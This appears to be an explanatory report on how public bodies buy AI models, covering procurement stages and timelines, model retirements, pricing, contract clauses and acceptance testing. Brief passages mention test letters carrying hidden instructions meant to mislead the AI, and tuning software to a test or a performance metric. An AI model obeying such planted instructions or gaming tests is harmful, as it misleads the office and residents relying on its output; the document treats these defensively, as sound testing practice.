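Rules and names differ between countries, but a public software purchase usually goes through the stages below. Some overlap, and small purchases skip several.

| Stage | What happens | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Staff describe the job and the result they want | Against buying something nobody uses |
| Budget | Managers or politicians set money aside | Control of public spending |
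| Market research | The buyer finds out what is on sale and at what price | Value and competition |
| Tender | The buyer publishes its requirements and invites bids | An equal chance for suppliers |
| Evaluation | Staff score the bids and test the products | Quality and honesty |
| Award | The buyer negotiates and signs | Price and legal rights |
| Protest | Losing bidders may challenge the decision | Fairness |
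| Security approval | An official accepts the risk of running the system | Personal data and other systems |
| Integration | Engineers connect the system to the office's records | Reliable service |
| Renewal | The buyer extends the contract, invites new bids or leaves | Value over time |

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases by four agencies. Several of them show the purpose of a particular purchasing stage, such as defining requirements. The Pentagon wanted Maven, a system that picks out potential targets in images, quickly, so it first funded the system without well-defined requirements. Officials then found they couldn't hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries they needed, and they are now adding performance requirements to later contracts.

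Checks on price and quality have also been worthwhile. The Army turned down a proposal for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tried software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicide risk, but dropped it before full use because the improvement over existing tools didn't justify the extra cost.

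In the United States, a losing bidder can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has up to 100 days to decide. The agency usually has to hold off on the work until GAO rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) says companies filed 1,688 cases in the year to September 2025. GAO upheld 53 of the 380 protests it decided on their merits, or 14%. But protesters got some kind of relief in 52% of cases. Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) explains that this figure includes cases where agencies voluntarily corrected their own procedure. Some agencies may give way just to save time, but a rate that high suggests many complaints had substance.

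Security approval matters especially for AI, because the supplier usually runs the model on its own computers. Letters about parking permits contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details. Someone has to find out where that text goes, who can read it and whether the supplier may train on it. In its guidance, the White House budget office tells agencies to get an official's authorisation before using an AI system.

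### How long the stages take

The best measurements cover only the middle of the purchasing process. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) counts the days from the call for bids to the signature for about 235,000 Pentagon contracts and orders, each worth more than $250,000 and signed between October 2018 and September 2022.

| Type of purchase | Median days from call for bids to signature |
|---|---|
| Order under an existing contract | 21 |
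| Information technology, all types | 25 |
| New stand-alone contract | 97 |
| New stand-alone contract, $10 million to $50 million | 132 |
| New stand-alone contract, $50 million to $250 million | 213 |
| New stand-alone contract, $250 million or more | 322 |
| New umbrella contract for later orders | 179 |

The 25-day figure for information technology probably includes many orders under umbrella contracts. These orders are quick because the buyer has already chosen the suppliers and agreed the main terms, which took a median of 179 days. Large purchases have become slower. The median for contracts and orders worth $50 million or more rose from 185 days in 2019 to 255 in 2022, while the median for smaller ones fell from 36 to 29.

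Competition doesn't explain most of the delay. In 2022, stand-alone contracts of $50 million or more took 262 days with competition and 207 without. In 2021, the competitive contracts were faster, at 235 days compared with 268 for the rest. An agency that skips competition therefore can't count on awarding a contract sooner.

These figures leave out everything before the call for bids, such as market research, and everything after the contract is signed, such as security approval. VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award, with up to a year for contract approval alone. They added that agencies are no longer buying innovation at that pace. The officials were describing what can happen, not a measured average, but their account shows how much the medians may miss.

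The European Court of Auditors found in *Public procurement in the EU* (2023) that award procedures took about 96 days on average in 2021, up from about 63 in 2011, despite a reform in between that was meant to simplify the rules. EU law requires some of this time. In an open tender, buyers must normally give bidders at least 30 days to respond electronically, then wait at least 10 days before signing so that losing bidders can object. The European average covers works, goods and services, so it doesn't show whether Europe is faster or slower than the Pentagon.

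### Why a fast route may not help

The Pentagon has a separate route for urgent weapons projects, called the "middle tier of acquisition", that is meant to get equipment into use within five years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that this route was often no faster than the ordinary one (Robertson, 2024, *Pentagon’s contracting speed lane sometimes no faster, says watchdog*). Some project plans included five years of prototyping followed by another five of development. GAO warned that troops might wait more than a decade for equipment that was no longer relevant.

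GAO's later reviews point to immature technology as a cause. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) examined seven finished projects that had joined the fast route with immature technology and found that none was ready for production or use at the end. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 projects that joined between 2018 and 2025 had started with immature technology. The ordinary route is also slow, with the Pentagon's largest programmes now taking an average of more than 12 years to deliver.

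Unlike some public purchases, an AI model already on sale doesn't have to be developed first. But a faster purchasing process saves time only if paperwork was causing the delay. If an office keeps its records in a system that no AI tool can access, signing the contract sooner just means a longer wait for integration.

A shortcut can also leave the buyer with less control. The US disaster agency, FEMA, wanted AI to help local communities write plans for reducing damage from natural hazards. It couldn't meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. GAO reports that FEMA therefore couldn't require the supplier to keep testing the tool after the award. By February 2026, FEMA had stopped using the tool.

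### An 18-month purchase, June 2025 to November 2026

Suppose a US agency decides in June 2025 to use AI to draft letters and check forms, under a new $20 million contract. The tender takes 132 days, GAO's median for a contract of that size. A losing bidder protests, which takes about three and a half months. Staff are due to start using the system on 1 December 2026. The other durations are assumptions.

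The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Changelog* and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's calendar of retirements.

| Stage | Dates | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Need and budget | June to August 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5 |
| Market research and specification | September to November 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro |
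| Tender, evaluation and award | December 2025 to mid-April 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Protest | Mid-April to July 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and announced the end of GPT-5 |
| Security approval | August to October 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic announced the end of Sonnet 4.5 |
| Integration | November 2026 | Anthropic switched off Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November |

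Suppose the winning bid used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about three months old when bids came in. Anthropic retired it the day before the agency's staff were due to start. A bid using GPT-5 would have been little better, because OpenAI is shutting that model down on 11 December.

A different start date would remove the coincidence but not the underlying problem. In this example, nearly a year passes between the bids and the first day of use, which is most of a typical model's life. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly 12 months, Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14, and GPT-5 will have lasted 16. OpenAI's o3 is unusual at almost 20 months.

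The service wouldn't necessarily stop. The supplier could switch to Claude Sonnet 5.5, the replacement Anthropic recommends. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through services with their own retirement dates, and OpenAI sometimes lets customers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. But if the supplier switches, the agency will be using a model it has never evaluated, and much of its paperwork will be out of date.

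The agency wrote the specification in autumn 2025, when agents could handle only much shorter jobs than they could a year later. A requirement that the tool only suggest text for a clerk to copy might have been sensible then. By December 2026, it could prevent the agency from trying an agent that also looks up the file and fills in the form.

Test results can go out of date during a purchase. Sonnet 4.5's mistakes on the agency's forms are a poor guide to the mistakes Sonnet 5.5 will make. This can happen even when the product name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made both models worse at reading images, and it advised customers who use images to run their tests again. An agency that had tested GPT-6 Sol on scanned forms on 23 September would have underestimated how well the model reads them after the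 fix.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. Suppose an office sends a model 100 million tokens a month and gets back 20 million. The table uses OpenAI's standard prices per million tokens. The July prices are calculated from the size of the later cuts.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price in | Price out | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
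| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $1,100 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $800 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $400 |

A buyer who fixed a price in July would soon have been paying almost three times as much as a new buyer, if the newer model used the same number of tokens. OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its model for simple high-volume work, by 80% three weeks after releasing it. But officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, told GAO that new versions of models often cost much more than the old ones.

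In the example, officials had nearly finished reviewing a system built on Sonnet 4.5 for security approval when its replacement appeared in late September. The agency's rules determine how much of the work they would have to repeat. Their findings about the office's own network should still hold, but any findings about how the model handles malicious instructions might not.

The connection between the model and the office's software can also break. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, a service that developers used to build AI assistants, and developers had to move to a different one. In October, Anthropic removed three settings from the newest version of its interface, including one that controls how varied a model's answers are. Software that still sends those settings to that version gets an error message instead of an answer.

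In December, the agency could still use its description of the job, its rules for handling data and its old cases with known right answers. It could run those cases on Sonnet 5.5 within days if it had kept them separate from the first model's results.

### What officials said in August 2026

Anil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department adviser who said that AI capabilities double about every seven months, told the same Virginia forum that market research from six months earlier "is no longer relevant by the time you write a contract", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*. In the 18-month example, the agency began its market research in September 2025 and signed the contract in mid-April, when its oldest findings were more than six months old.

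The six-month limit is reasonable for prices and test scores, but too strict for other market research, such as which suppliers accept government data rules, what other agencies regret buying and whether a product works with existing software. Those findings usually stay valid for longer. A senior GSA official gave GAO a more useful warning, comparing today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s. An agency shouldn't commit itself to an AI company just before a competitor overtakes that company, as Google overtook AltaVista.

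Chaudhry's planning figure was already outdated. It matches METR's March 2025 estimate, but METR had published a faster recent rate in January 2026, seven months before the forum. At the January rate, task length would grow about 18-fold over an 18-month purchase, instead of sixfold. An agency that uses a growth rate in its business case should record the rate's publication date and check for a newer one before signing.

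The OneGov programme negotiates discounts for the whole government. Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's office for IT products, said it had saved $1.6 billion, about $1.4 billion of it from limited-time AI offers. GovCIO Media & Research reports that some manufacturers had already agreed to extend their offers, and that GSA was working on more. Still, an agency that bases a three-year budget on an introductory discount could face a much higher bill when the offer ends.

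NASA was using AI to speed up purchasing itself. Geoffrey Sage of its procurement office said the agency was introducing AI for market research and drafting requirements, partly because it had lost procurement staff. This could shorten the early stages, which GAO's award figures leave out, but not a protest or a legal waiting period.

Chaudhry's remedy was to place orders under government-wide contracts, with a fixed price for each six months of work. In a separate GovCIO Media & Research interview, *DOT Advisor*, he argued that traditional multi-year IT contracts are poorly suited to rapid advances in AI.

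### When supply stops

Buyers focused on the risk of being stuck with an old model may overlook the risk of losing access to a new one. For planned retirements, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and OpenAI promises at least six months for its main ones, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster change.

Those promises cover models that customers connect to their own software. In the ChatGPT app, notice can be much shorter. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o and several other models would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. GPT-5.1 left on 11 March, four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. An office that relied on GPT-5.1 in the app therefore had to adjust a year earlier than one that had connected the model to its own software, where it will work until April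 2027.

A government can cut off a model faster than that. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Judging by Anthropic's release dates, these were probably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had come out three days before the order.

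The interruption lasted 19 days. A customer who had immediately moved an essential service to one of those models would have had to move it back or wait, while customers on older Claude models were presumably unaffected. Always using the newest model therefore carries a risk that test scores don't measure. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so access to a new model can also be delayed.

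The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has lasted much longer. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

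Courts have split over designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

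This risk extends beyond agencies that buy directly from Anthropic. A buyer may not know that a software product is built on Claude, and the company that makes it could have to replace the model to keep its defence customers. The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Most AI companies have that ability because they run and update their own models, so the same argument could one day apply to one of Anthropic's rivals.

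## Which contract terms let a buyer keep up with new models?

A public body can't buy as fast as AI companies release models, but it can sign a contract that lets the model change without a new purchase. It then needs time to test each new model on its own work, and a realistic way to leave the contract if the tests go badly. US federal rules have covered much of this since 2025. There is little evidence yet of how well these rules work, partly because the most detailed ones took effect only in October 2026.

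### Buying a result instead of a named model

Suppose the town hall's permit office asks bidders for drafting software that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5. The winner has to supply that model even after better ones appear, and can't fulfil the contract once Anthropic retires the model. If the office instead asks for usable drafts of at least 90% of its routine letters, at a stated price per letter, the supplier can use any model that meets those terms.

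The White House budget office strongly encourages federal agencies to base AI contracts on results. An agency can, for example, describe the outcome it wants and let bidders propose how to reach it. The rules are in memorandum M-25-22, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). They apply to tenders issued since 30 September 2025 and to older contracts when an agency renews them, but not to national security systems.

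The main drawback is the work of measuring performance. Vought tells officials to expect a more active role in monitoring it, and a supplier can easily exploit a careless definition of success. If the permit office counts only the letters that the software answers, the supplier can reach 90% by passing every hard letter to a clerk. The office should therefore count those letters as failures or limit how many can be passed on.

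A specification can also include jobs that no model does well enough yet. In 2025 the office might have included looking up a resident's file as an optional extra with its own price. It could then have added that job once a model passed a test for it, without paying in advance or running a new tender.

### Replacing the model

A replacement clause covers the current model and any successor the buyer accepts. Either side should be able to propose a new model, but the supplier shouldn't be able to impose one. Suppliers often prefer automatic upgrades because one version is cheaper to run than two. But an upgrade can break a working system, since a model with a higher average score may fail on letters the old one handled.

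Vought encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet performance standards before a new version goes live, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. A supplier can go back only while the old version is still available, and for most commercial models the developer decides how long that is. The supplier will also probably raise its price to cover the cost of running two versions side by side.

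Buyers in the European Union have to plan for replacing a model before they publish a tender. Under Article 72 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a large change to a running contract usually requires a new competition. One exception covers changes that the original documents described clearly and precisely, as long as they don't alter the overall nature of the contract. A clause that specifies who may propose a new model, which test it must pass and how the price may change is more likely to qualify than a sentence about "future improvements", which might not be precise enough.

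### Keeping the model separate from everything else

Replacing a model is cheaper if the rest of the system is kept separate from it. The permit office could keep its letters, instructions and test cases in its own storage, and send every request through a small piece of connecting software. If a developer changes how its model accepts requests, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, engineers only have to fix the connecting software. This setup takes more work to build, and the office may have to give up features that only one supplier offers. Instructions written for one model may also work less well with another, so the office always needs to test a replacement.

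The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requires a similar design. In a January 2026 memorandum, it told managers who buy AI to use modular systems (Department of War, 2026). Suppliers must document the connections between the parts well enough for another company to work on them without the main contractor's help.

A separate model is of little use if the supplier holds the data. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, published a draft clause in June 2026 that would have required suppliers to export government data, including uploaded documents and the history of exchanges with the model, in open or standard formats. It would also have barred suppliers from imposing extra costs that seriously hindered a move to another service. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for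 companies that sell to the government, objected that exports beyond what a supplier's normal tools provide cost money and could expose trade secrets.

A buyer can reasonably accept the supplier's normal export tool if it tries the tool before signing. The permit office could export 100 letters with their replies and load them into a rival's product. If that takes an engineer a week, the export right is worth much less than it seems.

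The contract needs a separate clause on prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to do a job. The draft gave the government ownership of prompts it submitted or others created for it, but the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted contractors to keep prompt libraries they had developed independently. Both positions are reasonable, so the contract should list which prompts the buyer may take. The buyer also needs to export everything before the contract ends, because the draft required suppliers to delete government data then.

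### Notice of changes, and time to use it

GSA wrote the clause for contracts in which a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, processes government data. An earlier version, from March 2026, covered all AI systems and banned AI components from foreign companies. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June version dropped the outright ban, exempted common products such as word processors and greatly expanded the rules on notice.

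| Event | Notice required in the June draft |
|---|---|
| Planned replacement or major change of a model | 30 days before |
| Retirement of a model | 30 days before, with access to the successor for a minimum evaluation period |
| A change that makes answers less accurate or less safe | Within 7 days of finding it |
| Emergency change | Immediately |

Thirty days' notice may be too short. If the permit office needs 10 working days to test a new model, 15 for a security review of the change, and 10 to adjust its software and brief staff, it needs seven weeks in total. The 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises its customers would be enough only if the software vendor passed it on quickly.

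Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counted more than 75 comments on the clause. Many sellers objected that they don't control the models they use. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said a contractor can't force a developer to give advance notice of a change, and may learn of it only from the developer's release notes. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the clause. Nvidia warned that the clause would shut out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and couldn't meet the conditions.

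The sellers are right that a contractor can't report what it doesn't know. A buyer can instead require the contractor to forward any published notice within three working days, and can check the developer's retirement calendar itself. Nvidia's point also matters, because an open-weight model is a useful fallback: an office with its own copy can keep using it for as long as it likes. The office would have to pay for the computers and security work, and Nvidia would benefit because it sells the chips.

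GSA issued the clause at the start of October as a "deviation" from its usual regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October and included some of the changes that industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

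The issued clause still combines notice, access to the successor model, and testing by the buyer. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy this structure but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A small council can't assume that either, and may have to join a larger buyer's contract to get such terms.

### Short periods and several suppliers

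An option period is a contract extension that the buyer can accept or decline when the current term ends. A one-year contract with four six-month options can last three years, but the buyer can leave at four points before then. Some US state contracts for AI last several times as long as any model. They run for a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026).

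Suppliers charge more per month when they can't count on a long contract. If connecting the system costs $120,000, the supplier needs to recover about $3,300 a month if it can count on three years and $10,000 a month if it can count on only one. The buyer can avoid the higher monthly price by paying for the connection separately at the start. It should also decide on each option several months before the period ends, because it can realistically decline only if another system can take over in time.

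An umbrella contract with two or three suppliers makes it easier to switch between them, because the buyer can place each order with whichever supplier does best on its tests. However, the buyer gives up some volume discount and may have to pay for more than one security review and system integration. A fixed list of suppliers can also go out of date. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, public bodies can instead set up a "dynamic market", a list of approved suppliers that new companies can join at any time, but they must still hold a competition for each purchase.

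Sharing a contract has a similar trade-off. US states often let other states and local governments use contracts they have negotiated, so those governments don't have to run their own tenders. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many governments into the same terms. Before joining such a contract, a council should check whether it includes the right to replace the model.

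### Prices that follow the market down

A large discount can still be a bad deal if it applies to an old price. In the earlier example of OpenAI's prices, the monthly bill fell from $1,100 in July 2026 to $400 with a newer model in September. A buyer who had fixed a price at 50% off in July would still have paid $550 in September, more than the $400 a new customer paid with no discount. A buyer with 50% off the current list price would have paid $200 after switching to the new model.

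With a percentage discount, the buyer's price rises and falls with the supplier's, so the contract also needs a price ceiling. Some buyers ask for "most-favoured" pricing, in which the supplier promises not to charge similar customers less. This doesn't help if a rival supplier becomes much cheaper, so a buyer can also compare rivals' public prices before taking up each option.

GSA's OneGov agreements show how quickly price terms for AI can change. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini. These deals were due to expire in September 2026, and FedScoop reported the month before that there was still no public plan for what would follow.

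| Supplier | First offer | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | A nominal $1 | 40% off usage |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | First offer extended to 28 February 2027 |

GSA announced the new OpenAI terms on 10 September, 20 days before the old ones ended. At OpenAI's standard fee of $15 per user per month, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $180,000 a year before usage charges. The new agreement drops that fee, according to MeriTalk, but an agency preparing its budget in the summer couldn't have known that. Notice was even shorter for Gemini. Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the deal lapsed on a Sunday in November and GSA's website showed the extension two days later.

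A cheap offer can lock a buyer in even if the contract has no lock-in clause. During a year of nearly free use, staff write prompts, connect the tool to their records and get used to it. If switching to a rival would then take 300 hours of work at $50 an hour, the supplier can charge up to $15,000 more than the rival before the buyer would save money by switching. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares federal AI deals to the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government in the early 2020s, and concludes that such offers are never really free.

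The offers did benefit agencies by letting them try AI before committing to a long purchase. GSA says it launched the offers because agencies wanted this, and that they expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. But employees with access may not use the tools, and GSA's savings figures don't measure whether public services improved. An agency can get most of the benefit with less risk if it agrees at the start on the price it will pay after the trial, sets the trial's end date and keeps a list of the work that depends on the tool.

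The newer agreements charge for usage, with no minimum. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement also includes most-favoured pricing and a review after one year. These terms make it easier to leave but make bills harder to predict. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, quotes an analyst's warning that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. If 95 clerks each use $10 of AI a month and five colleagues each use $600 running agents, those five account for about three quarters of the bill. A monthly spending limit for each user prevents surprise bills but may also stop the most productive work.

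For the permit office, the main terms might look like this:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Result | Usable drafts for at least 90% of routine letters |
| New models | Either side may propose one, but it must pass the office's test before staff use it |
| Notice | The supplier forwards the developer's notices within three working days and offers the successor for testing at once |
| Length | One year, then four six-month options |
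| Data | Free export of letters, replies and listed prompts, with a trial export every year |
| Price | A fixed percentage off the current list price, with a ceiling |

### Testing every new model on the office's own work

The right to refuse a model is useful only if the buyer can tell whether the model is good enough. A buyer can check this with an acceptance test, which a product must pass before the buyer agrees to use it. For AI, the buyer has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Vought requires federal contracts to let agencies test regularly, for example every three or six months. For independent tests, agencies must use their own data, keep it from the supplier and make it as similar as possible to the real work. Europe's model contract clauses for AI leave acceptance to the rest of the contract, so a buyer who relies on them has to write its own test.

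The number of cases determines how much the result can tell the buyer. A standard formula gives the margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the score, n is the number of cases, and 1.96 sets the usual 95% confidence level. A score of 90% on 100 cases has a margin of about 6 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so it falls to about 3 points with 400 cases and about 1.5 with 1,600.

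The permit office could use 400 letters chosen at random from the past year and add 100 difficult ones, such as appeals, letters in poor English and letters with hidden instructions meant to mislead the AI. It should score the two groups separately, because the difficult letters would make the software look worse than it is in daily use.

If the office wants a true rate of at least 90%, its pass mark has to be higher to allow for luck. For example, it could require 372 usable drafts out of 400, or 93%.

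| Model's true rate of usable drafts | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 88% | Under 1% |
| 90% | About 2% |
| 93% | About 55% |
| 95% | About 97% |

This pass mark protects the office from weak models, but it also rejects nearly half of the models with a true rate of 93%. The office can reduce that problem by testing more cases, or it can lower the mark if clerks will check every draft.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The office could count one point against a model for each draft that a clerk has to rewrite and five for each draft with a wrong fee or date, and allow no more than 60 points over the 400 letters. A model with 20 drafts to rewrite and eight wrong fees would just pass, with 372 usable drafts and 60 points. A model with only 15 bad drafts, all with wrong fees, would fail with 75 points, although 96% of its drafts were usable. A model would fail outright if even one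 draft revealed another resident's address.

A test can't rule out the worst errors, even if the model makes none. A model that reveals no private details in 400 test letters could still reveal them in as many as about 0.75% of its replies, or about 65 letters a year at 35 replies a day. The test therefore can't justify sending replies without a human check, unless another safeguard catches private details.

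Two clerks should mark each draft without knowing who or what wrote it, and a third should settle disagreements. The office could mix in 50 replies written by staff to see how people score on the same scale. If only 91% of those are usable, the software would have to do better than staff to reach a pass mark of 93%. At three minutes a letter, two clerks would need about 55 hours between them to mark all 550.

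When a new model arrives, the office should compare it with the old one letter by letter. Suppose the old model produced 372 usable drafts and the new one 376, because it fixed 24 of the old failures but failed on 20 letters that the old one got right. The gain is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about three, so the office can't tell which model is better overall. But someone should still read the 20 new failures. If most of them concern permits for disabled residents, the upgrade would harm those residents even though the average went up.

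The head of the permit office should approve the quality of the drafts, because that person is responsible for the letters. A security official should approve the handling of data, and the contract manager should confirm the price. Any of them should be able to stop the change. The supplier can see the total score and the kinds of error, but not the marking guide, so it can't tune the software to the test.

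The margins above cover only chance in the choice of letters. Clerks may also mark inconsistently, and a model may answer the same letter differently on another day. Next year's letters may concern new rules, so the office should replace some of the cases every year. It could also test the model on 50 letters a month to catch unannounced changes. If the model's true success rate is 93%, eight or more failures in 50 would happen by chance only about once in four years of monthly checks, so the office would then have good reason to investigate.

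There is no good evidence yet that buyers who test this way get better results than those who don't. The closest case is FEMA's abandoned planning tool, but nothing shows that further testing would have saved it.

### New models within 30 days

The Department of War has set the most ambitious target for keeping up. In a January memorandum, it ordered its AI office to get the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. The department argues in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model doesn't behave as its users intend.

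The 30-day deadline is feasible if officials have already approved the system around the model and need to review only what changed. Skipping that review is much riskier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety tests for AI, especially for open-ended uses. If so, officials could meet the deadline without learning whether the new model is safe for its intended use. No public evidence yet shows how often the Pentagon meets the deadline or whether faster updates have improved its work.

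Outside reviews may not make up for a rushed internal one. Dudley reports that the small federal office that checks the security of cloud services was an early target of the Trump administration's cuts. Suppliers also pay the assessors who verify their security claims, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient.

Most buyers could adopt a safer version of the Pentagon's rule by requiring suppliers to offer each new model for testing within 30 days, and letting the officials who sign off on the test decide when to start using the model. A short delay can help, since an office that had spent 30 days testing Claude Fable 5 after its June 2026 release would probably have avoided the 19 days when customers couldn't use it.

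## Should an institution act now, wait or prepare for several outcomes?

Flexible contract terms make it less risky to buy AI early. Waiting for stronger models might still be better, but it saves time only on long jobs that can't switch to better technology once started, and few office projects are like that. Most institutions should probably start small, put off commitments they can't reverse, and decide in advance which results would make them change course.

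### When waiting pays

In 1999, five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when to put off a long computer calculation. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. If the calculation is long enough, someone who waits, buys a faster machine and then starts will finish before someone who starts today. The finishing time is:

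finishing time = s + W × e^(−g × s)

Here s is the delay, W is how long the job would take at today's speed, and g is the rate at which speed grows. Waiting one more month delays the start by a month but shortens the job by roughly a fraction g of its length. If speed doubles every year, g is about 5.8% a month. A month's wait then takes about two months off a 36-month job, so the job finishes sooner, but it takes less than a month off a 12-month job, which therefore finishes later.

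Waiting therefore pays only while the job would still take longer than 1 ÷ g, or 17.3 months in this case. The best moment to start is when the job has shrunk to exactly that length, which gives the best delay:

best delay = (1 ÷ g) × ln(g × W)

For a 36-month job, g × W is about 2.08 and its natural logarithm (ln) is 0.73, so the best delay is about 13 months. The job then takes another 17 months and finishes in month 30.

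| Delay | A 12-month job finishes after | A 36-month job finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 36 months |
| 6 months | 14.5 months | 31.5 months |
| 13 months | 18.7 months | 30 months |
| 24 months | 27 months | 33 months |

Gottbrath and colleagues assumed a slower doubling time of 18 months and found that only calculations longer than 26 months were worth delaying. Someone with a 41-month calculation would do best to wait a year, but would finish only about three months sooner.

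The rule also depends on a forecast. Suppose the owner of the 36-month job waits 13 months, but speed doubles only every two years. The job finishes after almost 38 months, later than if it had started at once. If speed does not improve at all, it finishes after 49 months. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on scientific computing that gives a similar rule, warns that Moore's law, the long-running trend of doubling computer power, is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

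### Why the rule rarely fits an office

The astronomers' rule assumes that whoever starts today must keep using today's machine. If the owner of the 36-month job can instead switch to a machine twice as fast after a year, the remaining 24 months' worth of work takes only 12 months. The job finishes in month 24, six months earlier than if the owner had waited for the best time to start. An office whose contract lets it change models is in a similar position, provided that changing is cheap.

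Ethan Mollick, an academic at the Wharton business school, applied the rule to AI in January 2024, in One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. He began with a trip to Barnard's Star that would take 12,000 years with today's rockets and less than 50 with a fusion drive that nobody has built yet. Anyone who left now would be overtaken by later travellers using the faster drive. A reader pointed out in a comment that the first travellers can't fit the new engine on the way. A team already working on an AI project can switch to a new model and keep its data, tests and knowledge of the problem.

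Mollick thought some of his projects could have waited. He had spent a lot of time on a board game that takes teams through the steps of inventing something, and was discussing an improved version when GPT-4 came out. He then wrote instructions that had the model follow the same steps and produce a list of ideas in minutes. But he says he could never have written those instructions without first spending years building games. An institution that waits for the perfect drafting tool similarly misses the chance to learn which letters are hard, who should check them and what a good reply looks like.

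An institution that waits also loses the benefits it could have had in the meantime. A drafting tool saves time from its first month, unlike a long calculation, which is useless until it finishes. If today's model saves an office 50 hours a month and next year's will save 100, an office that starts now and upgrades next year saves 600 more hours than one that waits a year to start.

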